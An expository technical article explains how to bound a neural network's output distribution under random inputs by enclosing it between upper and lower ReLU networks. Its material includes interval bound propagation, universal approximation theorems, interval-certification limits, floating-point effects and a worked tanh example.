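# Bounding a neural network's output distribution with upper and lower ReLU networks

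## Random inputs, output distributions and two kinds of guarantee

Bounding a neural network's output distribution means computing guaranteed limits on the probabilities of its outputs when its input is random. A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, but inputs often come from noisy measurements, so the output varies too. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) bound this variation by enclosing the network between two simpler ones, one never below it and one never above it. From these they compute lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output is below any chosen value.

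For example, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied a network for ground-based aircraft maintenance that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings. EASA's April 2023 report *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes their use of formal methods (mathematical proof techniques for engineered systems) to check the network's stability and robustness. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) then released the estimator as a public test problem for verification tools. Suppose the sensor readings are noisy and a planner replaces a bearing once the estimate drops below 100 hours. The planner would want to know the probability that it does so. This probability describes the network's estimate, not the bearing's actual remaining life, because a badly trained network can be wrong about bearings even when its output distribution is known exactly.

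### Networks and their linear regions

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a vector x and returns

σ(Wx + b)

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of constants called biases, and σ is the activation function, a fixed function that acts on every coordinate separately. Each coordinate of the result is a neuron. Without σ the layers would collapse into a single affine function, a weighted sum plus a constant. Two activation functions matter most here: tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which is max(0, x).

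A network that uses only ReLU is piecewise linear. *Piecewise Linear Transformation* (Krapf, Hagn and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition, in which the input region divides into finitely many polytopes (bounded shapes with flat sides) and the network is one affine function on each. These polytopes are called the network's linear regions.

One neuron is enough to see this. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and let the neuron compute

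h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5).

The allowed inputs form a square, which is an example of an input box, a bounded closed hyperrectangle with one interval for each input. The line 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.5 divides the square into two linear regions. On one side h equals 0, and on the other it equals 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. If the neuron used tanh instead of ReLU, its output would curve everywhere, so the square could not be divided into linear regions. These regions make exact integration possible, which is why ReLU networks are used to bound a tanh network.

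### Interval bound propagation

Computing more precise bounds first requires a range of possible values for each neuron. Interval bound propagation finds these ranges quickly by passing the input box through the layers with interval arithmetic. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. After the weighted sum, the centre is Wμ + b and the radius is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W.

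For the neuron above, both inputs have centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The new centre is 2(0.5) − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the new radius is 2(0.5) + 1(0.5) = 1.5, so the sum lies between −1.5 and 1.5. ReLU and tanh never decrease, so applying them to the two endpoints gives the output ranges, which are [0, 1.5] for the ReLU neuron and about [−0.905, 0.905] for the tanh neuron. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

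This range is exact for a single neuron but can be much too wide deeper in a network. If a second, identical neuron is placed beside the first and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is 0 for every input. Interval arithmetic returns [−1.5, 1.5] because it treats the two neurons as if they varied independently. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are often loose for arbitrary networks, though they found that a network can learn to keep them tight if the training penalises loose ones. Kofnov and colleagues use interval arithmetic mainly to find the interval on which they must bound each activation function. Looseness makes that interval longer than necessary, which adds work but does not make the bounds false.

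### Worst case, probability and confidence

Suppose the toy neuron has a safety limit of 1. Worst-case verification checks whether the output stays at or below 1 for every input in the box. Here it does not, because the input (1, 0) gives 1.5. Most work on verifying neural networks addresses this worst-case question. For noisy inputs the answer can be unhelpful, because a single bad corner of the box makes the check fail, however rarely the noise reaches it.

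The probability that the output stays at or below 1 depends on the input density, a non-negative function φ whose integral over any part of the box gives the probability that the input falls there. If all points of the square are equally likely, the probability of a region equals its area. The neuron exceeds 1 only in a triangle with corners (0.75, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), whose area is 1/16, so the output stays at or below 1 with probability 15/16, or 0.9375. A density concentrated near (1, 0) would give a far lower probability for the same neuron and box.

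The cumulative distribution function (cdf) F gives, for each limit y, the probability F(y) that the output is at most y. Here F(1) = 0.9375, and F(0) = 0.5 because half of the square gives an output of exactly 0. A single value with positive probability is called an atom, and it appears as a jump in the cdf. ReLU networks easily produce atoms, which complicate some of the convergence results.

In a network of realistic size, the probability can't be read off as the area of a triangle, so one has to ask how certain the computed value is. One can estimate the probability by running the network on 1,000 independently drawn random inputs and counting how often the output respects the limit. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws, the observed frequency falls within 0.043 of the true probability in at least 95% of such experiments. This is a confidence statement,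 meaning that it has a small stated chance of being false. Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020) warn in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* that statistical methods may also underestimate the effect of unlikely inputs that lead to bad behaviour.

The other method gives a bound that is certain to hold. It cuts the square into four equal quarters and runs interval bound propagation on each. In three of them, the computed range never exceeds 1. In the remaining quarter, where x₁ is at least 0.5 and x₂ at most 0.5, it reaches 1.5, so that quarter stays undecided. The probability of respecting the limit is therefore between 0.75 and 1. This interval is far wider than the one from sampling, but it doesn't depend on random samples, and finer cuts narrow it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026)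 refines this idea and tests it on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. For one of these networks, under Gaussian input noise, the paper reports a probability between 0.9847 and 1 of satisfying a safety rule that forbids the network to advise "clear of conflict".

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) argues that bounds that hold with certainty are preferable in high-risk applications. That seems right when there is enough compute for either kind of bound. The advantage is smaller than it sounds, though, because drawing more samples quickly reduces the chance that a sampling-based bound is wrong, and neither method protects against an input density that misdescribes the real noise. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026)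 addresses this last problem by giving sound bounds on the probability of a linear safety property when the input distribution, and the dependence between inputs, are only imprecisely known. It leaves implementation to future work.

### Sound and complete

Boetius and colleagues call a verification method sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if, for any network, it produces one or the other in finite time. Both terms also apply to bounds on probabilities. A sound method never states a false bound, and a complete method eventually answers every question of the kind it addresses.

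Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete. The difference between the two identical neurons never exceeds 1, for example, but the computed range of [−1.5, 1.5] does not prove this. Splitting the box into ever smaller pieces and repeating the calculation can restore completeness. But if a true probability exactly equals the required threshold, the lower and upper bounds can keep converging on it without ever showing whether the requirement is met. Boetius and colleagues therefore exclude such ties when proving their algorithm complete. They describe sampling-based methods as "probably sound" because those methods give valid proofs only with a preset probability.

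Soundness always refers to a mathematical model, so a proof about real numbers does not by itself guarantee anything about a processor that rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit the order and precision of floating-point operations. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

### The problem stated formally

Fix a trained network f, with all its weights and biases. Let X be a random input with density φ on an input box K. The output is Y = f(X), and its cdf is

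F(y) = P(f(X) ≤ y) = ∫ φ(x) dx, taken over all x in K with f(x) ≤ y.

The task is to find two functions L and U, the cdf bounds, such that

L(y) ≤ F(y) ≤ U(y) for every y.

Kofnov and colleagues require φ to be bounded and piecewise continuous. They also point out that L and U need not be cdfs, because L may never reach 1 and U may never fall to 0.

In the bearing example, L(100) and U(100) are lower and upper bounds on the probability that the estimate is at most 100 hours. In applications where outputs above a limit y are dangerous, the probability of exceeding y lies between 1 − U(y) and 1 − L(y). If L(y) = 0.92 and U(y) = 0.95, that probability is between 0.05 and 0.08. Because the bounds hold for every y, an engineer can change the limit later without a new proof. The methods of Li and colleagues and of Boetius and colleagues instead start from a stated property, which suits some questions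 better. For example, Boetius and colleagues can check whether a hiring network accepts disadvantaged applicants at no less than 80% of the rate for advantaged ones, which is a condition on a ratio of probabilities rather than on a single point of a cdf.

The box is a real restriction because no bounded box contains all of a Gaussian noise distribution, which has no largest value. Li and colleagues work inside a region that holds, say, more than 99.999% of the probability. For the final bounds to hold for the original noise, they must include the probability outside that region.

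In this problem, only the input is random, and the network's weights are fixed. Krapf and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the model and its parameters. A Bayesian neural network represents epistemic uncertainty by giving every weight a probability distribution. Bounding its output is a related but much larger problem because, as Boetius and colleagues note, networks typically have vastly more parameters than inputs. L and U show how input noise spreads through one particular network, but not whether different training data would have produced a different one.

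### The method in four steps

Kofnov and colleagues get from a trained network to L and U as follows.

1. **Bound the activations.** Interval bound propagation supplies a range for each neuron. On that range they place one piecewise linear function on or above the activation function and another on or below it. The published version, *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, covers activations that are continuous, monotonic and piecewise twice continuously differentiable, tanh among them.
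2. **Assemble two ReLU networks.** Joined layer by layer, these pieces form an upper ReLU network, never below the original on the box, and a lower one, never above it. The largest gap allowed between either network and the original is the tolerance, ε, and more pieces make it as small as one likes. The universal approximation theorem promises good approximations of this general type; the construction also keeps each one on the correct side.
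3. **Bound the input density.** A general φ has no convenient exact integral, so they enclose it between simpler functions, polynomial on each of many small pieces of the box.
4. **Integrate.** On each linear region a ReLU network is affine, so the inputs that keep its output at or below y form a polytope. Integrating the simplified densities over these polytopes and adding up the results gives L(y) and U(y).

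## What universal approximation theorems prove and what they leave out

Kofnov and colleagues replace a smooth network with ReLU networks, which only works if ReLU networks can approximate smooth functions closely. Universal approximation theorems prove that they can, but don't show how to bound a particular trained network from above and below. Most of them also don't specify how large the approximating network has to be.

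### The classical theorem

Take a continuous function f on a compact region K (for present purposes a closed and bounded one, such as an input box) and any tolerance ε > 0. If the activation function is continuous and is not a polynomial, then there is a network g with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of neurons followed by a weighted sum, such that

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in K.

Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025) trace the history of universal approximation theorems in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*. In 1989 Cybenko, and separately Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, proved universal approximation for sigmoidal activations, which rise from 0 to 1. Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken extended the result in 1993 to every activation that is not a polynomial. Polynomials must be excluded because a one-layer network with an activation of degree 3,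 for example, is itself a polynomial of degree at most 3, however many neurons it has.

The conditions on f and K also matter. If f jumps by 1 at some point, any continuous network has an error of at least 1/2 near the jump. If K were the whole real line, no ReLU network could stay close to x², because a ReLU network with one input is a straight line beyond its last kink. The theorem's error bound is uniform, meaning that ε limits the largest error on K. This is stronger than limiting the average error, since a network with a small average error can still be far off on a small part of the box. A trained network with continuous activations is a continuous function, so it can be the target f on an input box.

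Sutherland's (2025) lecture notes, *Universal Approximation*, sketch a proof for sigmoidal activations. The proof starts with sums of exponentials exp(w·x). The product of two such sums is another such sum, which allows the use of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a general result on approximating continuous functions. The theorem guarantees that some such sum is within ε/2 of f. Each exponential depends only on the single number w·x, so a combination of sigmoids can replace it, with the replacements adding at most ε/2 of error in total. The proof gives no procedure for choosing the exponentials.

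### Joining points with line segments

For ReLU and a single input there is a much more direct proof. Let f be a function on [0, 1] with Lipschitz constant M, which means that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ M|x − x′| for all x and x′. Mark the points of its graph at 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1 and join neighbours with line segments. If the slopes of the segments are s₁, …, s_k and xᵢ = i/k, the joined-up curve is

g(x) = f(0) + s₁ReLU(x) + (s₂ − s₁)ReLU(x − x₁) + … + (s_k − s_{k−1})ReLU(x − x_{k−1}).

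Each neuron switches on at one marked point and changes the slope there, so k segments need k neurons.

To bound the error, take an x that lies a fraction t of the way along its segment. There g(x) is a weighted average of the two endpoint values, with weights 1 − t and t. The Lipschitz condition puts f(x) within Mt/k of the left value and within M(1 − t)/k of the right one. The error is therefore at most

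(1 − t)·Mt/k + t·M(1 − t)/k = 2t(1 − t)M/k ≤ M/(2k).

So ⌈M/(2ε)⌉ neurons are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. With M = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 50 neurons. Sutherland proves the corresponding result for threshold neurons, which output only 0 or 1 and so produce a staircase. That proof needs ⌈M/ε⌉ neurons, or 100 in this example.

Smooth functions need far fewer segments. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in absolute value, so the standard error bound for linear interpolation guarantees the same accuracy on [0, 1] with four segments.

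The joined-up curve is close to f but doesn't bound it. The segments lie above tanh to the left of 0, where it bends upwards, and below tanh to the right, where it bends downwards. On an interval that contains 0, the curve is therefore too high in some places and too low in others.

### Shifting an approximation to get an enclosure

A simple shift fixes this. Suppose a ReLU network N satisfies |N(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in K. Then −ε ≤ f(x) − N(x) ≤ ε, and adding N(x) throughout gives

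N(x) − ε ≤ f(x) ≤ N(x) + ε.

N + ε and N − ε are still ReLU networks, since only the output bias changes. The upper network exceeds f by (N(x) − f(x)) + ε, which lies between 0 and 2ε, and the lower network falls below f by an amount in the same range. An approximation within δ/2 therefore gives enclosing networks within δ of f.

This proves that every continuous function on a box, and so every trained network with continuous activations, has arbitrarily tight upper and lower ReLU networks. On a fixed box it also gives sequences that tighten monotonically, as in the theorem of Kofnov and colleagues. Shifting each approximation up by twice its tolerance ε puts it between f + ε and f + 3ε. If ε shrinks by a factor of three at each step, the next upper network never rises above the current one. On a given box, the Kofnov theorem therefore adds little to the classical one as an existence claim,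 but its proof constructs the bounding networks explicitly from the trained network's weights.

The shift argument can't do that, because it starts from a network N and an error bound ε that nobody has supplied. Maiale and colleagues note that most universal approximation results give neither the weights of the approximating network nor the width or depth it needs. One could instead train a network to imitate f, but training isn't guaranteed to succeed. Sutherland notes that even fitting a single ReLU neuron under squared loss is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

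Suppose training goes well anyway, and an engineer has a ReLU network N that seems to match a tanh network f with five inputs, each between 0 and 1. Test inputs give the error only at those inputs, but the shift requires the largest error over the whole box. If the engineer can prove that f − N changes by at most 10 times the largest change in any input, they can bound this error by cutting the box into cells of side 0.01 and comparing the networks at the centre of each cell. Every point is within 0.005 of a centre in each coordinate, so the true maximum exceeds the largest measured error by at most 0.05. This takes 100⁵ comparisons, or ten billion, and with ten inputs it would take 10²⁰.

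### How large the networks must be

The size of the approximating networks grows with dimension in the same way. Sutherland describes a construction that cuts the unit cube into cells of side δ, small enough that f varies by at most ε within each. The number of neurons grows like 1/δᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. For a function that changes no faster than its inputs and ε = 0.1, the construction needs about 10 cells with one input, 100,000 with five and 10 billion with ten. Sutherland says this exponential growth is unavoidable for arbitrary continuous functions.

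The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) extends the line-segment idea to d inputs by replacing segments with simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts). A grid with m steps along each axis gives d!·(2 + m)ᵈ simplices, and the bound on the network's width is proportional to that number. With m = 10, there are 288 simplices for two inputs and about 30 million for five.

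*Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (2018) relates approximation error to the number of weights, p. For Lipschitz functions of d variables, constant-depth networks whose weights vary continuously with the target can achieve an error that falls like p^(−1/d). Very deep networks can reach p^(−2/d), the fastest rate possible, but a small change in the target can then require a sudden change in the weights.

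*Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* (2021) separates the two dimensions of size. It covers Hölder functions, for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ λ‖x − y‖^α with α between 0 and 1. A ReLU network with width of order w and depth of order ℓ can reach an error of order

λ√d · (w²ℓ² ln w)^(−α/d).

For a Lipschitz function, α is 1. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the error then means increasing the product of width and depth by a factor of 2^(d/2), which is 4 for four inputs and 1,024 for twenty.

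Smoother targets need smaller networks for the same accuracy. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) replaces α with a smoothness order s that can exceed 1, and its rate, (w²ℓ² log w)^(−s/d), closes the remaining gap to the information-theoretic limit. With s = 4 and twenty inputs, halving the error requires increasing the product of width and depth by a factor of about 6 instead of 1,024, though constants hidden in the rate also matter in practice. Joining points on a regular grid does not exploit this much smoothness, so the textbook builds deep ReLU networks that approximate polynomials.

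Counting neurons also leaves out the size of the weights. Maiale and colleagues study networks in which the product of the layers' weight norms is capped, which limits how steep the network can be. They cite a 2018 result by Huster, Chiang and Chadha that, under certain constraints of this kind, ReLU networks cannot approximate even the absolute value function.

All these rates are for the hardest function in a class. A trained network with a few dozen neurons is much easier to approximate because its internal structure is known. Kofnov and colleagues use that structure to approximate each activation function separately. They cite the universal approximation theorem at this step, but an activation function has only one input, so joining points on its graph with straight lines is enough, and the exponent d plays no role. The input dimension matters later, when one has to count linear regions.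 They need the full theorem only for a separate result on the output distribution of an arbitrary continuous function, which has no layers to approximate one by one.

### Networks with tight interval bounds

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different output bounds from interval bound propagation. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives two ReLU networks that exactly compute the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 afterwards. On the input interval [0, 1], interval arithmetic returns [0, 1] for one network and [0, 1.5] for the other.

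This is easy to reproduce by hand. The network ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) computes the function, and interval arithmetic gives its output range as [0, 1]. Splitting the inner neuron into two copies with weights −1.5 and +0.5 leaves the function unchanged, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent, so the sum inside the outer ReLU ranges over [−0.5, 1.5] and the output over [0, 1.5].

Baader and colleagues proved that a well-behaved network always exists. Let f be continuous on a compact region, and for any box B in the region let l and u be the smallest and largest values of f on B. For every δ > 0 there is a ReLU network whose computed interval on B, written n♯(B), satisfies

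[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

for all boxes B at once. A box can be a single point, so the classical theorem is a special case.

The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. It approximates each slice with a sum of local bumps, clipped so that the error from interval arithmetic is at most the slice's height. For any box, at most four slices lose precision, two near the lower end of f's range on that box and two near the upper end, so each computed bound is off by at most δ.

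*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to "squashable" activations. An activation is squashable if it is non-decreasing and levels off at two different values, or if a small network can build such a function from it. Tanh meets the first condition, and ReLU meets the second because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. Multiplying the input by a large number makes the rise almost vertical, and the difference between two such steps is close to 1 on an interval and close to 0 away from it. The construction uses these differences to approximate f box by box. It grows exponentially with the size of the domain, which Wang and colleagues link to the hardness of approximating a network's range.

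The theorem does not guarantee that n♯(B) bounds f. It allows the computed interval to fall short of the true range by up to δ at either end, and Wang and colleagues say explicitly that the interval need not contain that range. For example, Baader and colleagues approximate f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2] with five slices, so δ = 1.6. For inputs in [−1, 1] the computed interval is [−2, 1.2], but f(1) = 2. The interval is a sound bound on the approximating network but not on f. Widening both ends by δ, using the shift argument again, gives [−3.6, 2.8], which contains the true range.

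Baader and colleagues explain that if someone has trained a good network, another network exists that is as accurate and that interval arithmetic can certify as well as a complete verifier certifies the original. Using this result would mean finding and deploying that other network, which doesn't help someone who has to assess a network already in service. Kofnov and colleagues leave the trained network as it is and build upper and lower networks around it. Those bounds hold at every input, which the later integration over linear regions requires.

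### Where interval arithmetic cannot be exact

Interval universal approximation gets within any δ > 0 of the true range. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, showed that δ cannot always be zero. Their example has three points on a line, with negative labels at −2 and 2 and a positive label at 0. The network 1 − |x| gives the right sign at every point less than 1 away from any of the three. It can be written with ReLUs as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and its true range on the interval [−r, r] is [1 − r, 1]. Interval arithmetic bounds the two ReLU terms separately and returns [1 − 2r, 1], so it can prove the output positive only for r below 1/2.

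A better network can certify radii above 1/2, but Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network allows interval arithmetic to certify every radius below 1. A continuous network with the right signs must equal 0 at both −1 and 1. They show that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, some interval strictly between those points has a computed range that includes that value. Here that interval lies inside (−1, 1), where the output is positive, but its computed range includes 0.

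The limit is much tighter for networks with a single hidden layer. Consider points that lie two units apart and have alternating labels. When there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them, no network with one hidden layer admits an interval proof that the label is constant within a radius α of each point. With α = 0.5, half the largest possible radius, nine points are too many. One hidden layer is enough for classical universal approximation, so certifiability by intervals requires more depth.

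Mirman and colleagues offered these results as an explanation for low certified accuracy in practice. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best certified accuracy was then about 60%, compared with more than 95% for ordinary accuracy. Their explanation seems too strong for deep networks.

The impossibility result for deep networks applies only in the limiting case. For any fixed radius below 1, even 0.999, interval universal approximation guarantees a network that interval arithmetic can certify on the three points. A more likely obstacle is that such networks are very large and hard to find by training. The published version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (2022), states the central result more narrowly, saying that one cannot build a non-invertible function so that interval analysis is precise everywhere.

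### The floating-point theorem

All of these theorems assume exact real numbers. Software works with floating-point numbers, a finite set, and rounds after every operation. The earlier proofs do not survive this change. Baader and colleagues, for example, build their bumps from a small network that returns the smaller of two numbers:

½[ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)].

If x = 1 and y is a positive number so small that both 1 + y and 1 − y round to 1, this network returns 0 instead of y.

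Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore proved a separate theorem for networks that round, in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. The target can be any real function on [−1, 1]ᵈ, continuous or not, with its values rounded to floating-point numbers. For ReLU, tanh and most other common activations, there is a floating-point network whose computed interval on every box runs exactly from the smallest to the largest rounded value. Here δ is zero, so the interval contains the range of the rounded target.

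This doesn't contradict Mirman and colleagues, because a floating-point network has only finitely many inputs to get right. But the common 32-bit format has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1, which gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of inputs. The proof uses networks that detect individual boxes and adds them up over all the boxes in a set, so it doesn't show how to build a network of practical size.

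Rounding also changes which activations work. Over the real numbers, a network with the identity activation, σ(x) = x, is affine, so it can approximate only affine functions. In floating point, the theorem holds even for the identity, because rounding errors make the network nonlinear. Conversely, an activation that is constant over the whole range of representable numbers and changes only beyond it satisfies the theorem of Wang and colleagues but is useless in floating point.

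Hwang and colleagues round the endpoints of their intervals to the nearest floating-point number, as the network does, so the intervals enclose the values that the software computes. Conventional interval arithmetic rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up to enclose the exact real values. Hwang and colleagues also fix the order in which the network adds its terms, since a different order can give a different sum.

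## How the upper and lower ReLU networks are built

Kofnov and colleagues build both bounding networks from the trained network. They keep its weights and biases and place piecewise linear bounds on each activation function. The signs of the weights determine where each bound is used.

Their enclosure theorem applies to a feedforward network f of any width and depth, provided its activation functions are continuous, non-decreasing and reasonably smooth. For every input box K and tolerance ε > 0, the construction gives an upper ReLU network f_up and a lower ReLU network f_low such that

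0 ≤ f_up(x) − f(x) < ε and 0 ≤ f(x) − f_low(x) < ε for every x in K.

With suitable refinements, the upper networks decrease towards f and the lower ones increase towards it. The proof consists of the algorithm described below.

### Bounding one activation function

Each neuron computes a weighted sum z and applies its activation function σ. The algorithm first uses interval bound propagation to find an interval [l, u] that contains z for every input in the box.

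Next, the algorithm cuts [l, u] at every kink and every inflection point of σ, so that σ is convex (bending upwards) or concave (bending downwards) on each part. For tanh, the only cut is at 0. The user decides how many segments to divide each part into. Where σ is linear, both bounds equal σ, so ReLU neurons in the original network cause no error.

Take a segment [a, b] on which σ is convex. A chord between two points of a convex curve lies on or above the curve, and a tangent lies on or below it. The upper bound therefore consists of two chords that meet on the curve at the midpoint m = (a + b)/2. Their slopes are

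(σ(m) − σ(a))/(m − a) and (σ(b) − σ(m))/(b − m).

The lower bound follows the tangent at a until it meets the tangent at b, and follows the second tangent from there. The two tangents meet at

c = [σ(a) − σ(b) − aσ′(a) + bσ′(b)] / [σ′(b) − σ′(a)].

On a concave segment, tangents form the upper bound and chords form the lower bound. At a kink, the algorithm uses the one-sided derivative from inside the segment.

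Both bounds equal σ at a and b, so the pieces from neighbouring segments join without a jump, making the upper bound σ_up and the lower bound σ_low continuous piecewise linear functions. The algorithm turns each bound into a weighted sum of ReLUs with one neuron per linear piece, as with the joined line segments earlier. This sum is constant to the left of l and continues with the last slope to the right of u, so it never decreases if the slopes are non-negative.

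### Joining the neurons

Suppose every neuron aₖ in one layer has an upper and a lower bound, and a neuron in the next layer computes z = w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ + b. The algorithm computes an upper bound z_up on this sum by replacing each aₖ with its upper bound where wₖ is positive and its lower bound where wₖ is negative. Swapping the upper and lower bounds gives the lower bound z_low. The algorithm then applies σ_up to z_up and σ_low to z_low, and moves on to the next layer.

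To see that σ_up(z_up) really is an upper bound on σ(z), split the difference in two:

σ_up(z_up) − σ(z) = [σ_up(z_up) − σ_up(z)] + [σ_up(z) − σ(z)].

The first bracket is nonnegative because z_up ≥ z and σ_up never decreases. The second is nonnegative because z lies in [l, u], where σ_up ≥ σ. The same argument with the inequalities reversed proves the lower bound. The first layer receives the exact inputs, so the enclosure holds layer by layer up to the output.

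The proof needs a monotone activation for the first bracket. The slopes of σ_up are slopes of chords and tangents of σ, which are non-negative if σ never decreases. Without that condition, the enclosure can fail. For example, suppose σ(z) = z² and the true sum is −1, with an upper bound of −0.5. Squaring gives 1 for the true value but only 0.25 for the supposed upper bound.

The argument requires only that the true z lies in [l, u], so a more precise method of finding ranges could replace interval bound propagation.

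Bounding networks are still much more precise than plain interval arithmetic because they are functions of the input. For example, when the outputs of two identical first-layer ReLU neurons are subtracted, both bounding networks give 0 for every input, whereas interval arithmetic gave [−1.5, 1.5].

The upper and lower networks have as many layers as the original, because each ReLU sum merges with the weighted sums before and after it, but their layers are wider. For example, a tanh neuron whose range includes both negative and positive values might have k segments on each side of 0. Each bound then has 2k chords on one side and k + 1 different tangents on the other, since neighbouring segments share a tangent. This takes 3k + 1 ReLUs per bound. If the next layer has weights of both signs, the upper network needs both bounds on this neuron. With k = 10, as many as 62 ReLU neurons then replace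 one tanh neuron, and the number of linear regions grows too.

### A worked example

Consider the small network

f(x) = tanh(x) − 0.25·tanh(2x), with x between 0 and 1.

It has two hidden neurons, and their output weights are 1 and −0.25. The weighted sums lie in [0, 1] and [0, 2]. On both intervals tanh is concave, so one segment per neuron is enough to run the algorithm. Tangents at the ends give the upper bounds, and chords through the midpoint give the lower bounds. Written in terms of x, with rounded coefficients, they are:

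| | tanh(x) | tanh(2x) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | x up to 0.5890, then 0.4200x + 0.3416 | 2x up to 0.4426, then 0.1413x + 0.8227 |
| Lower bound | 0.9242x up to 0.5, then 0.5990x + 0.1626 | 1.5232x up to 0.5, then 0.4049x + 0.5592 |

The second neuron has a negative output weight. To get f_up, one therefore takes the upper bound on tanh(x) and subtracts a quarter of the lower bound on tanh(2x):

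- f_up(x) = 0.6192x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5
- f_up(x) = 0.8988x − 0.1398 for 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.5890
- f_up(x) = 0.3188x + 0.2018 for 0.5890 ≤ x ≤ 1

The lower network combines the lower bound on tanh(x) with the upper bound on tanh(2x):

- f_low(x) = 0.4242x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.4426
- f_low(x) = 0.8889x − 0.2057 for 0.4426 ≤ x ≤ 0.5
- f_low(x) = 0.5636x − 0.0430 for 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1

At x = 0.5, f is 0.272 and the bounds are 0.239 and 0.310. The upper function is at most 0.067 above f, at x = 0.589, and the lower function is at most 0.051 below it, at x = 0.443. Before rounding, both functions equal f at x = 0 and x = 1, so they give its exact range, from 0 to about 0.521. Interval arithmetic gives −0.241 to 0.762.

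Rounding the coefficients can easily make a correctly constructed bound false. At x = 1 the rounded f_low gives 0.5206, while the true value is 0.52059, so the "lower" function is slightly too high. In *OVERT*, an algorithm for verifying systems with neural network controllers, Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) shift every upper bound up and every lower bound down by a small amount. The bounds then don't touch the function, so floating-point errors are less likely to invalidate them.

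### How fast the bounds tighten

The gap between σ and its bounds depends on how sharply σ bends. Suppose that on a segment [a, b] of width h the second derivative of σ is at most M in absolute value. By Taylor's theorem, the tangent at a is within M(z − a)²/2 of σ(z), and the tangent at b is within M(b − z)²/2. The bound uses the closer tangent at each point, and every z is within h/2 of one end, so the tangent gap is at most

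M(h/2)²/2 = Mh²/8.

A chord across an interval of width w has an interpolation error of at most Mw²/8, by the standard bound. Each chord here covers half a segment of width h, so the chord gap is at most Mh²/32. Doubling the number of segments divides both limits by four.

The errors then pass through the later layers. Write:

- e_l for the largest gap between any neuron in layer l and either of its bounds, over all inputs in the box
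- δ_l for the largest gap between an activation function in layer l and its piecewise linear bounds
- λ_l for the Lipschitz constant of the activation, which is its steepest slope
- S_l for the largest absolute row sum of the weight matrix, meaning the largest total of absolute weights into one neuron.

The bound z_up exceeds z by at most S_l·e_(l−1). No chord or tangent of σ is steeper than λ_l, so the first bracket in the proof above is at most λ_l·S_l·e_(l−1). The second is at most δ_l. Adding them gives

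e_l ≤ S_l·λ_l·e_(l−1) + δ_l, with e_0 = 0.

For a fixed network and box, the final error therefore shrinks in proportion to h², but the constant can be large. For example, a network might have three tanh layers and a linear output layer, with S = 3 throughout and the same δ in each tanh layer. Since tanh has λ = 1, the errors after the three layers are at most δ, 4δ and 13δ, and the output error is at most 39δ. To guarantee an output error of at most 0.01, each activation needs bounds within about 0.00026. With M = 0.77 for tanh, this requires segments of width 0.052, or 118 segments for a neuron whose sum ranges from −3 to 3.

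Such guarantees are usually pessimistic. For the two-neuron example, the recursion bounds the error by 0.48, about seven times the largest actual gap. It assumes that both neurons have the larger of their two maximum gaps, and that these gaps occur at the same input. In practice, one would compute f_up − f_low directly. The recursion is mainly useful for proving convergence.

Kofnov and colleagues prove convergence differently. They argue that the upper bounds on σ decrease and the lower bounds increase as the segments get smaller. They then apply Dini's theorem, by which a monotone sequence of continuous functions on a compact set converges uniformly if it converges at each point to a continuous function.

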